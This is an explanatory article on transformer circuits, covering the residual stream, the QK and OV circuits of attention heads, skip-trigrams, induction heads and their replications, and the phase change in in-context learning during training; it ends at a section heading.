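# Circuits in Transformers: The Mathematical Framework and Induction Heads

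## The residual stream and the two circuits inside an attention head

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other current language model. It predicts what comes next in a text by multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers. Some of those numbers, the weights, stay fixed once training ends and encode the procedure the model has learned. Engineers didn't write this procedure, so mechanistic interpretability tries to recover it, roughly as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code. Much of the field organizes its findings around circuits, which are groups of connected parts within a network that together perform a computation a person can follow.

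The circuits programme began with image recognition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) made three claims, which it called "deliberately speculative". The first is that networks consist of features, which are directions in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers it computes for a given input). A feature is often a single neuron, and might respond to a curve or a dog's snout. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks, though the evidence for this was anecdotal at the time. The paper's best example was a set of curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1. The weights from an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one are positive along an arc, so the later detector fires when small pieces of curve line up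 into a larger one.

That way of working starts from neurons with a recognizable meaning, but Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, had little success interpreting neurons in the language models they studied at the AI company Anthropic. Transformers also contain attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another and have no counterpart in the older image networks. The vector that carries information between layers is also hard to interpret, because its individual coordinates need not mean anything. So Elhage and colleagues rewrote the transformer's arithmetic in an equivalent form whose pieces are easier to interpret. They tried it on models with at most two layers (GPT-3 has 96), and it led them to the induction head, a head that continues repeated sequences.

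### From token to prediction

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In these models, the vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. A decoder-only transformer, such as GPT-3, predicts the next token at every position in a text, using only the tokens up to and including that position.

In a sentence that opens "President Barack", the model first looks up a vector for the token "Barack" in the embedding matrix, W_E. This vector has 768 numbers in most of the models that Elhage and colleagues trained. The vector then passes through a series of blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Attention layers in these models typically have twelve heads. Each head assigns weights, which sum to one, to the current position and all earlier ones. It uses these weights, called its attention pattern, to blend information from those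 positions. At "Barack", a head might draw mostly on "President". The layer then adds the heads' outputs to the vector.

The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, usually four times as long, which gives 3,072 numbers, called neurons, in a model of this width. Each neuron goes through a nonlinear function that pushes negative values to zero or close to it, and a second matrix reduces the result to 768 numbers. The layer also adds its output to the vector, and then the next block begins. Transformers usually have from 12 to 96 or more blocks, according to the textbook chapter *Transformers*.

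After the last block, the unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "Obama", the loss is about 0.7 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss.

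### A running sum

The word "add" in that account does a lot of work. No layer replaces the vector at a position; each one only adds to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes it out for a model with both kinds of layer:

stream after layer ℓ = embedding + Σₖ (attention outputₖ + MLP outputₖ), with k running from 1 to ℓ

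Each term in the sum depends on the terms before it, because each layer computes its output from the current stream. But the stream itself is only a running total, so it can be separated into each component's contribution.

A layer reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix of input weights, and writes to it by multiplying its own result by a matrix of output weights and adding the product to the stream. On the blog Made of Bugs, Elhage compares the stream to an opaque data structure with only two operations: taking a dot product with a chosen vector, which returns a number, and adding an update. Such complete linearity is rare. Even the residual networks for images that the design comes from apply nonlinear functions on the stream or where layers access it.

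Reading from the stream and writing to it are both matrix multiplications, so they can be combined into a single matrix. Suppose an early layer produces activations a and writes W_O¹a into the stream. A later layer multiplies the whole stream by W_I², so the part of its input due to the early layer is W_I²W_O¹a. The product W_I²W_O¹ acts like a set of direct connections between the two layers, even if many others lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call these connections virtual weights. For two MLP layers, the product has a row for each later neuron and a column for each earlier one, and each entry gives the strength of the direct connection between that pair. These entries are the transformer's nearest equivalent to the weights between curve detectors that Olah and colleagues inspected. The product omits indirect routes, in which an intermediate layer can read the same signal, transform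 it and pass on something else.

Another advantage of virtual weights over the raw numbers in the stream is that they don't change when the stream is rotated. If we multiply every writing matrix by a rotation R of the 768-dimensional space and every reading matrix by its inverse R⁻¹, the two cancel in each virtual weight matrix, since W_I R⁻¹R W_O = W_I W_O. The model computes exactly what it did before, although every coordinate of the stream holds a different number. The stream therefore has no privileged basis, meaning the architecture gives no reason for coordinate 417 to mean anything in particular. MLP neurons do have a privileged basis, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result.

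The residual stream of a trained model can favour some coordinates over others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values. If features lay in random directions, these extremes should be spread across all the coordinates. The extremes persisted when the researchers replaced the model's normalization step with one that favours no coordinate. Rotating a model of this kind after training barely changed its loss, so it did not need its special coordinates to function. In another run, the researchers inserted a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers during training. The extremes then appeared in the coordinates the layers computed in, but no longer in those of the stream.

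They provisionally blamed Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each weight's update separately and so treats the existing coordinates as special. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, uses a thought experiment to explain how Adam differs from plain gradient descent. If you rotate a network's parameters, train it, and then undo the rotation, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) finds that, in a set of modern models, the special coordinates mainly help predict common tokens. The 2021 argument therefore holds for what a transformer can compute, but it was too strong to infer from it that single coordinates would contain nothing worth finding.

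The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons communicating through it. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In a 50-layer transformer, the layers before layer 25 therefore contain about 100 times more neurons than the stream has dimensions, and they have to communicate with about 100 times more neurons in the layers after it. Elhage and colleagues suspected that models do this by superposition, packing many signals into overlapping directions. Token embeddings concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves some room for other signals, and two heads that each write to 64 dimensions can easily avoid interfering with each other. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until the end unless a later layer removes it. Some neurons may do this, since their output weights point almost opposite to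 their input weights, so they would subtract the signal they detect.

Some transformers now use more than one residual stream. According to *mHC* (2025), the residual connection kept its original form for a decade before hyper-connections replaced the single stream with several parallel ones, usually four at most. Learned weights set how each layer reads from the streams, how it writes back to them and how the streams mix. *GHC* (2026) reports that several recent large language models have adopted a simplified variant with no mixing between streams. Each stream in that variant is still a running sum, so much of the additive analysis should still apply. But where the reading and writing weights depend on the input, one fixed matrix of virtual weights can no longer describe the link between two layers.

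Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, note that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four mixing streams, blanked out two at a time and then restored one. In one pair, restoring either stream undid 75 to 81 percent of the damage on average, which suggests the two largely duplicate each other. In another pair the figures were 67 and 82 percent, although its streams were about as similar to each other on standard measures as those in the first pair.

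### Heads add up

The heads in an attention layer work separately, though standard descriptions make them appear to merge. In the original 2017 design, each head produces a result vector, the layer stacks these vectors into one long vector, and a single large output matrix multiplies the stack. In most of the models that Elhage and colleagues trained, twelve result vectors of 64 numbers each make a stack of 768.

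They do not. Cut the 768-by-768 output matrix into twelve vertical strips, each 64 columns wide. By the ordinary rules of matrix multiplication, the first strip only ever meets the result of the first head, the second strip that of the second head, and so on:

W_O [r¹; r²; …; r¹²] = W_O¹r¹ + W_O²r² + … + W_O¹²r¹²

Here rⁿ is the result of head n and W_Oⁿ is its strip. Stacking the results and multiplying once is therefore the same as multiplying each result by its own small output matrix and summing. Programmers prefer the stacked version because one large multiplication runs faster than several small ones. The sum is better for understanding the model because it separates what each head adds to the stream, so a researcher can examine one head's effect without the other eleven.

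### Where a head attends and what it moves

The usual recipe for one head has two parts. The head computes three short vectors from the stream at each position: a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x, where each of the three matrices is 64 by 768. The dot product of the query at the present position with the key at some other position gives an attention score. Softmax turns the scores into the attention pattern A, with scores for later positions masked out, so that A₅,₂ is the weight that position 5 places on position 2. That settles where the head attends. The rest of the recipe produces the output:

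1. Compute the value at every position: vⱼ = W_V xⱼ.
2. Blend the values according to the pattern: rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
3. Multiply by the head's output matrix: h(x)ᵢ = W_O rᵢ.

Substituting the first line into the second and the second into the third gives

h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V xⱼ)

The value vectors no longer need a separate term, because a single matrix, W_O W_V, transforms the vector at every position in the same way. The attention pattern A determines only the proportions in which the transformed vectors are mixed. If a head at the third token has attention weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, its output is 0.1 times the transformed first vector, plus 0.7 times the transformed second vector, plus 0.2 times the transformed third vector.

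Elhage and colleagues compress this into

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

where x now stands for the whole text, a grid with one vector per position. The sign ⊗, a tensor product, joins two operations that act on different sides of the grid. The operation on its left mixes across positions and treats all 768 coordinates alike. The one on its right changes the vector at each position and pays no regard to its neighbours. Neither interferes with the other, so it makes no difference whether a head transforms first and mixes afterwards or the reverse.

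The pattern simplifies in a similar way. The score between positions i and j is qᵢᵀkⱼ, or (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ), which equals xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ. For all positions at once:

A = softmax(xᵀ W_QᵀW_K x)

Queries and keys have vanished too, leaving a single matrix that takes in two stream vectors and returns a score. The mathematical name for such a thing is a bilinear form, and it need not be symmetric: "Barack" may score highly with "President" as its source while the reverse pairing scores low. (Working models also divide the scores by the square root of the head size, here 8, a constant that W_Q can absorb.)

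Each head splits into two circuits. The QK circuit, built on W_QᵀW_K, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, built on W_O W_V, determines what an attended position contributes. In a one-layer model, the stream that a head reads contains only the token embeddings, and Elhage and colleagues extend both circuits to the vocabulary. The QK circuit becomes W_EᵀW_QᵀW_K W_E, a table of scores for every possible pair of present and earlier tokens. The OV circuit becomes W_U W_O W_V W_E, a table of how much attending to each token would raise or lower the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

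These large matrices have low rank. Even the 768-by-768 versions are products of two matrices with a shared dimension of 64, so their rank is at most 64. The OV matrix therefore reads from at most 64 independent directions of the 768-dimensional stream and writes to at most 64. Because the rank is so low, merging the matrices adds entries without adding information. W_QᵀW_K has 589,824 entries, six times as many as W_Q and W_K together, and Elhage and colleagues say that running a model this way would be "horribly inefficient". McCormick (2025), who rebuilds attention around the merged matrices, still considers them the more fundamental description and a starting point for finding more efficient kinds of attention.

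There is good reason to side with McCormick on this, because a head's 64-dimensional queries and keys can rotate together without changing any attention score. Their coordinates are therefore as arbitrary as those of the stream, and only the product W_QᵀW_K affects what the model does. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tested this directly by training transformers that started out computing the same function and differed only by such rotations. The copies stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their W_QᵀW_K matrices differed by 56 percent in relative size. The split into queries and keys therefore influences which model Adam arrives at, even though it doesn't affect how a finished model behaves.

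### Frozen patterns and other simplifications

The same stream feeds both circuits, which raises a worry about separating them. Elhage and colleagues address it by running an attention-only model, one without MLP layers, twice. The first run records every head's attention pattern on a text, and the second holds those patterns fixed, whatever the scores would have been. In the second run, A is constant, which removes the model's only nonlinearity. Every remaining operation, from the embedding through the OV matrices and the additions to the unembedding, is linear. The logits are therefore a linear function of the input tokens and split exactly into a sum of contributions from each token.

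The decomposition is exact for the text that supplied the attention patterns. If one word changes, the real model computes new patterns, while the frozen model keeps the old ones. A full explanation therefore still needs the QK circuits to explain why each head attended where it did. Freezing the patterns also doesn't help in the same way with an ordinary transformer, because every MLP layer still contains a nonlinear function.

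Dropping the MLP layers is the framework's most drastic simplification. These layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues call their lack of progress on them "a major weakness of our work". They left the layers out partly for clarity, since attention raised problems that nobody had met in image networks, and partly because they had made more progress on attention heads.

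The other omissions are milder. The equations leave out biases, the constants a layer adds after multiplying, because a model can reproduce their effect with one extra dimension that always equals one. They also leave out position, because the models add information about word order just before computing queries and keys, so it influences the attention patterns but never enters the residual stream.

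Layer normalization rescales the residual stream each time a layer reads from it. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained used it, although the equations leave it out. Most of the operation is linear and can be merged into the neighbouring weights. The remaining step divides the vector by the spread of its values, a single number at each position that varies with the text. This division scales everything the layer reads at that position by the same factor, which preserves comparisons within that reading but makes it harder to compare the importance of routes through different layers.

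Little of this algebra was new. Elhage and colleagues write that, "for the most part", the observations "aren't in themselves novel". Dong and colleagues had already arrived at the same structure by expanding an attention network into separate paths while studying what such networks can express. Elhage and colleagues present their contribution as using this algebra to read a trained model's behaviour from its weights.

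## What attention heads do alone and in pairs

Once each head's matrices are merged, an attention-only model can be written as a product of a few factors, one per layer. Elhage and colleagues multiply out this product, a step they call path expansion, to get a sum in which each term is one route from an input token to an output logit. They do this for models with zero, one and two attention layers, and each added layer lets the model do something the smaller one can't.

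A model with no layers embeds the present token and unembeds it straight away:

T = W_U W_E

Nothing in this model moves information between positions, so it must predict the next token from the current one alone. At best, it can approximate bigram statistics, which are how often each token follows another in the training text. This is why W_U isn't the inverse of W_E, despite the name "unembedding". Training rewards the model for predicting "Obama" after "Barack", and an inverse would just return "Barack".

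The term W_U W_E reappears in the expansion of every larger transformer as the direct path, which runs down the residual stream without passing through any layer. Other paths in these models also predict some of the bigram statistics, and the direct path tends to predict the ones they don't. A typical example is "Obama" after "Barack", which doesn't follow from any general rule of grammar.

### One layer: skip-trigrams

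With one attention layer, the model is a product of three factors:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σₕ Aʰ ⊗ W_OVʰ) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

Here W_OVʰ is short for the merged matrix W_O W_V of head h, and Id is the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. Multiplying out gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σₕ Aʰ ⊗ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E)

A layer of twelve heads therefore has thirteen terms, one for the direct path and one for each head. Each head's term involves three tokens. The present token B attends to an earlier token A, which changes the logit of a possible next token C. Elhage and colleagues call the pattern "A … B C" a skip-trigram, and they found skip-trigrams in a trained model by searching for large entries in its QK and OV tables. One was "Israel … K" followed by "nes", as in Knesset, the name of Israel's parliament.

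Most of the heads use much of their capacity for copying. Their OV circuits raise the logit of whatever token they attend to and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. Their QK circuits attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next. Some heads can copy a word even when it is tokenized differently the second time. For example, " Ralph" with a leading space is a single token, but at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space, the name splits into "R" and "alph". At "R", these heads attend back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

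Examples from such large tables give only a partial picture, so Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to summarize how much a head copies in a single number. If M is a head's OV table, an eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ satisfies Mv = λv. When λ is positive, attending to the mixture of tokens represented by v raises the logits of that same mixture, which might be all plural words or one word in its various capitalizations. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a strong skew towards positive values suggests copying. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model copy, which agrees with what they saw when they read the tables directly.

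The eigenvalue test can mislead because it measures copying only on average. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which here is the total effect of all tokens on their own logits. For example, in a vocabulary of two tokens, attending to the first might lower its own logit by 1 and raise the other's by 3, while attending to the second raises its own by 4 and lowers the first's by 2. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, even though attending to the first token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not as proof.

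The split between the two circuits also produces a characteristic error. A table that covered every combination of three tokens could give each skip-trigram its own value f(a, b, c). A head has to build that value from two smaller pieces, roughly

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c)

where f₁ is how strongly b attends to a, and f₂ is how much attending to a raises the logit of c. Suppose a head raises the chance of "keep … in mind" and also of "keep … at bay". Then both "in" and "at" must attend to "keep", and attending to "keep" must raise both "mind" and "bay". The same head therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Other parts of the model can partly mask the mistake, and the trade is probably worth it for the model overall. But it is a failure that someone could predict from the weights before ever seeing the model make it, and Elhage and colleagues found many like it.

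"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding a one-layer attention-only transformer to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. There is "no longer any algorithmic mystery", but there are far too many entries for a person to hold in mind. Individual entries can also be misleading, since a head may give zero weight to a useful skip-trigram that another head already handles.

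### Two layers: three ways to combine heads

A second layer adds another bracket to the product. With twelve heads in each layer, the expansion has 169 terms: the direct path, 24 terms for single heads, and 144 for routes that pass through one head in each layer. Each of these two-head routes has the form

A²A¹ ⊗ (W_U W_OV² W_OV¹ W_E)

where the superscripts mark the layer. The later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved, and Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition, because the earlier head's output feeds the later head's values. The pair behaves like one extra head with its own attention pattern, A²A¹. If one head attends to the subject of a clause and another to the previous clause, together they could fetch the subject of the previous clause.

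These virtual heads mattered little in the small model that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* examined. The paper tested this by running the model repeatedly with its attention patterns frozen. The first run saved the heads' outputs but kept them out of the residual stream, which left only the direct path. The second run added those saved outputs back, which restored routes through a single head. The third used the outputs saved from the second, which restored routes through two heads. The drop in loss at each step measures how much the newly restored routes contribute. Routes through two heads reduced the loss only slightly, and among the single heads, those in the second layer seemed the most important.

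Freezing the patterns hides the other effect of a second layer, which is that earlier heads can change where later heads attend. At each position, write e for the token's embedding and u for what the first layer added to it. A second-layer head at position i scores position j as

(eᵢ + uᵢ)ᵀ W_QᵀW_K (eⱼ + uⱼ)

Multiplying out the attention score gives four terms. The term with eᵢ and eⱼ compares the two tokens, as in a one-layer model. The term with uᵢ and eⱼ is Q-composition, where an earlier head shapes the query. The term with eᵢ and uⱼ is K-composition, where an earlier head shapes the key. The last term combines both. Q- and K-composition make attention depend on the context around the two tokens as well as on the tokens themselves. Unlike V-composition, neither amounts to an extra head.

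### Building an induction head

K-composition with a previous-token head in the first layer is enough to continue a repeated sequence. At each position, a previous-token head attends to the position just before and copies information about the token there into the current position. After the first layer, the residual stream at each position therefore holds information about both the current token and the one before it.

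The induction head sits in the second layer. Its query comes from the present token, and its keys come from those records. The relevant part of its score is

eᵢᵀ W_QᵀW_K W_OV¹ eⱼ₋₁

which compares the present token with the token before position j. If the matrix in the middle gives high scores to identical tokens, the head attends to any position whose predecessor matches the present token. In other words, it attends to whatever came next last time. Its OV circuit then copies the token it finds there and raises that token's logit. When there is no match, the head rests on a special token at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

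Take the sequence "the cat sat the". Suppose a match scores 5, everything else scores 0, and full attention to a token raises its logit by 4. At the final "the", the head's attention comes out like this:

| Position | Token | Token before it | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | cat | the | 5 | 0.98 |
| 3 | sat | cat | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | the | sat | 0 | 0.007 |

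The softmax gives "cat" a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 0.98, so its logit rises by about 3.9. Its probability relative to a token whose logit is unchanged therefore increases about 50-fold.

In the reordered sequence "cat the sat the", the token after the earlier "the" is "sat", so the match moves to position 3 and the same circuit predicts "sat". A single layer without positional preferences must give the same prediction for both sequences, because its scores depend only on pairs of tokens and both sequences contain the same four tokens and end in "the". One-layer models do have some positional heads, and a preference for nearby tokens might separate these two short examples, but it wouldn't find the token after an earlier "the" when the distance varies.

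Elhage and colleagues found this at work in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. The name "Dursley" splits into " D", "urs" and "ley", and at a later "urs" an induction head attends to the earlier "ley". Anyone looking only at attention patterns would see that the second-layer head is doing something useful, but would probably miss what the previous-token head contributes, since its own pattern looks trivial. (Models such as GPT-2 that store position in the stream can also build induction heads another way.)

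### Testing the explanation

The hardest test used a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times, so statistics learned from ordinary text could not help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, as the explanation predicts.

Elhage and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, also looked at the weights. An induction head needs an OV circuit that copies and a K-composition term that matches identical tokens, and both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. When they plotted every head on these two measures, all the induction heads fell in the extreme positive corner. This is somewhat circular, because they had first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition. But strong composition could have had negative eigenvalues, and it doesn't show whether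 the OV circuit copies. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by their behaviour instead, and in small attention-only models their behavioural scores correlate well with these measures of the weights.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described an independent replication in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Redwood's two-layer models reliably formed previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. Removing a head increases the model's loss, and the researchers measured how much of that increase they avoided by replacing the head's attention with an idealized version instead. Perfect previous-token attention avoided 99 percent. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token if there were none, avoided about 65 percent. Adding matches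 on two tokens in a row, so that "A B C … A B" leads to C, avoided another 10 percent.

About a quarter of the induction head's effect remained unexplained, and Redwood Research re-examined it with a stricter method. *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation as a claim about which activations don't matter. If the claim is right, replacing those activations with ones from an unrelated text should not change the model's behaviour.

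In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, they applied this to two induction heads in a model with two layers of eight heads. They measured loss only after tokens where induction tends to help. Feeding the two heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the researchers asked how much of that gap each explanation could restore. The simple account makes three claims: queries come only from the present token's embedding, keys only from the previous-token head, and values only from the embedding of the attended token. Tested together, these restored just 35 percent. The researchers then loosened the account in stages:

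| Explanation | Queries alone | Keys alone | Values alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads contribute through their typical attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Three first-layer heads act as if attending only to the present token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
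| The previous-token head makes exceptions for some tokens | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The 99 percent and 35 percent results are compatible because the experiments removed different things. The replication changed only one head's attention pattern, while causal scrubbing removed every source of information that the explanation left out.

Queries were the weakest part of the simple account. Several first-layer heads attend heavily to the present token or to other copies of it, which changes that token's representation in a predictable way before the induction head reads it. The induction head still matches and copies, but it works with processed tokens and more than one token of context. The exceptions in the last row are more mundane. For example, after "a" or "an", the previous-token head often attends to a different token. These results come from a single small model, and the percentages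 fall when the loss covers every token. Even so, it is hard to treat the two-head circuit as a complete description of a trained induction head. Some of the researchers behind the induction-head work apparently never saw it as complete, since their guesses were roughly right when Redwood asked them to predict the simple account's score.

Elhage and colleagues also had to revise their account in the same direction. Their paper included a diagram of how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head. They measured this by taking the size of the product of the two heads' matrices and dividing it by the size of each matrix. In the original diagram, the only significant link was K-composition between one previous-token head and the induction heads.

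They later found a bug in the software library used to make the original diagram. To save time, the library reordered the matrices in a product, which is safe for calculating eigenvalues but not for the measure of size they were using. The faulty measure happened to be very sensitive to composition between a previous-token head and an induction head, and it filtered out other kinds of composition. The corrected diagram keeps that link and adds others. It shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, which fits what Redwood found about longer matches. The original diagram therefore made the model look simpler than it was.

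### The missing MLP layers

One third of a standard transformer's parameters lie outside the MLP layers, and this method can explain only some of them, because many attention heads in a full model read from MLP layers or write to them. However, Elhage and colleagues found circuits in larger models that consist only of attention heads and embeddings, including induction heads.

Path expansion still partly works when a model has MLP layers. In a one-layer transformer, it can show how much each token excites a given neuron, either directly or through a particular head. In the last MLP layer of any model, multiplying W_U by the layer's output weights shows how each neuron changes the logits. The nonlinear function between a neuron's input and output prevents any further multiplication, so someone has to work out what the neuron itself represents. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues could rarely do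 that. The main exceptions were neurons about 5 percent of the way through a model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

Several groups reported in late 2026 that neurons are much easier to read than this suggested. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argues for the working hypothesis that networks are largely legible as they stand. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that the new figure depends on the chosen thresholds, including how much weight to give weak activations.

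A technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise finds that neurons are sparse, can be described concisely and fire predictably. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. If these results hold up, they remove much of the obstacle that stopped Elhage and colleagues at the MLP layers. A list of what each neuron does still falls far short of explaining how billions of weights work together, and Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers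 understand may widen as models grow.

Two of the leading laboratories have moved away from full reverse engineering as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its shift in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, co-written by Neel Nanda, one of the main contributors to the 2021 framework. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activations and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

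## When induction heads form and how widely they recur

Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour on a test text, so they don't have to read a circuit from the weights. The test works on models of any size, at any point in training, so they could record when the heads appear and compare that with changes in the rest of the model.

### A behavioural test

The test text is a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy of itself. At each token in the copy, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the same token in the original sequence, which Olsson and colleagues call prefix matching. It must also copy, meaning its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, the head again can't rely on patterns learned from ordinary text.

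The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention to the correct token. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write it out for a sequence of n tokens that appears twice:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ Aᵢ,ᵢ₋ₙ₊₁, with i running from n + 1 to 2n

The test repeats a sequence of 50 tokens, so position 51 holds the same token as position 1, and the formula uses the head's attention from position 51 to position 2. A head that always put all its attention on the right position would score 1. Real heads fall on a continuum, but some clearly stand out from the rest. In very short contexts, a high score can arise by chance. A head with only four tokens to choose from needs a score of about 0.72 to stand out from random attention.

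The definition needs both prefix matching and copying. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but have a negative copying score, so they don't count as induction heads.

### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, training each once. Twelve were small models with one to six layers, half with MLP layers and half without. Another twelve had the same designs but were trained only on books. Six larger models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and the last four were part of an experiment with modified attention.

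Language models usually predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context. Olsson and colleagues use this improvement as their measure of in-context learning, a term other researchers more often use for picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Their measure, the token-loss difference, is the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th. They call it the in-context learning score and define it with the opposite sign. The loss uses natural logarithms, so the difference is measured in nats. A loss one nat lower means that the model gives the correct token about 2.7 times (a factor of e) as much probability.

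Early in training, the token-loss difference is below 0.15 nats. It then rises to about 0.4 nats in a short window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stays there for the rest of training. On a typical token, a difference of 0.15 nats means the model assigns about 16 percent more probability to the correct token at position 500 than at position 50, and 0.4 nats means about 49 percent more. The small models change somewhat sooner, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens.

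Induction heads form in the same window, which Olsson and colleagues call the phase change by analogy with melting ice. The loss curve also has a bump there, where progress briefly speeds up instead of continuing to slow down. The curve averages over many thousands of tokens, so most new abilities, such as arithmetic, would change it too little to notice. One-layer models form no induction heads, their loss curves have no bump, and their token-loss difference never rises much.

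The effect is easy to see in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. After the phase change, models are much better at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that has already appeared. They are worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before. We would expect both changes from a head that copies earlier continuations.

Surprisingly, the token-loss difference ends up at about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. Comparing other pairs of positions gives similar results. Larger models still predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measure begins. The measure therefore misses much of what larger models gain from the start of a text, though it detects the phase change well.

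### Are induction heads the cause?

The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads cause the improvement, and it is weaker evidence for the large models. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 snapshots of each small model during training but only 14 or 15 of each large one, at intervals that doubled. For most of the large models, one snapshot comes at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion, so almost the whole phase change can happen between them.

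Models that shared a dataset received the same examples in the same order, so something unusual in the data could have affected all of them. Models trained on books instead went through the same change, which makes this less likely. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the training settings that would explain the timing of the phase change. But the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was rising until 1.5 billion tokens, and this overlaps with the phase change in the small models.

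A common cause is harder to rule out. Models might learn a general ability to combine heads across layers during this window. Induction heads would then form alongside other mechanisms that improve predictions late in a text.

Olsson and colleagues went beyond timing by changing the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. In an ordinary one-layer model, the keys carry no information about the previous token. The modified models, which they call smeared-key models, blend each position's key with the one before it:

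new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Each head has its own trainable number α, which σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. The head works as usual when this value is 1, and uses the previous token's key in place of each token's own when it is 0. In "the cat sat the", a head with the value 0 would give "cat" the key of the first "the". The final "the" could then match that key directly, without help from an earlier head.

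If induction heads cause the phase change, smeared keys should make it appear in one-layer models and perhaps come earlier in deeper ones. The one-layer model did go through the phase change, and the two-layer model did so earlier than an ordinary two-layer model. The one-layer result also weakens the common-cause explanation, because that model has no earlier layer for its heads to combine with. However, smeared keys could help any mechanism that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens, and Olsson and colleagues tried them only in models with one or two layers. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement in in-context learning, so other mechanisms may also contribute in larger models.

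### Predicting when the heads form

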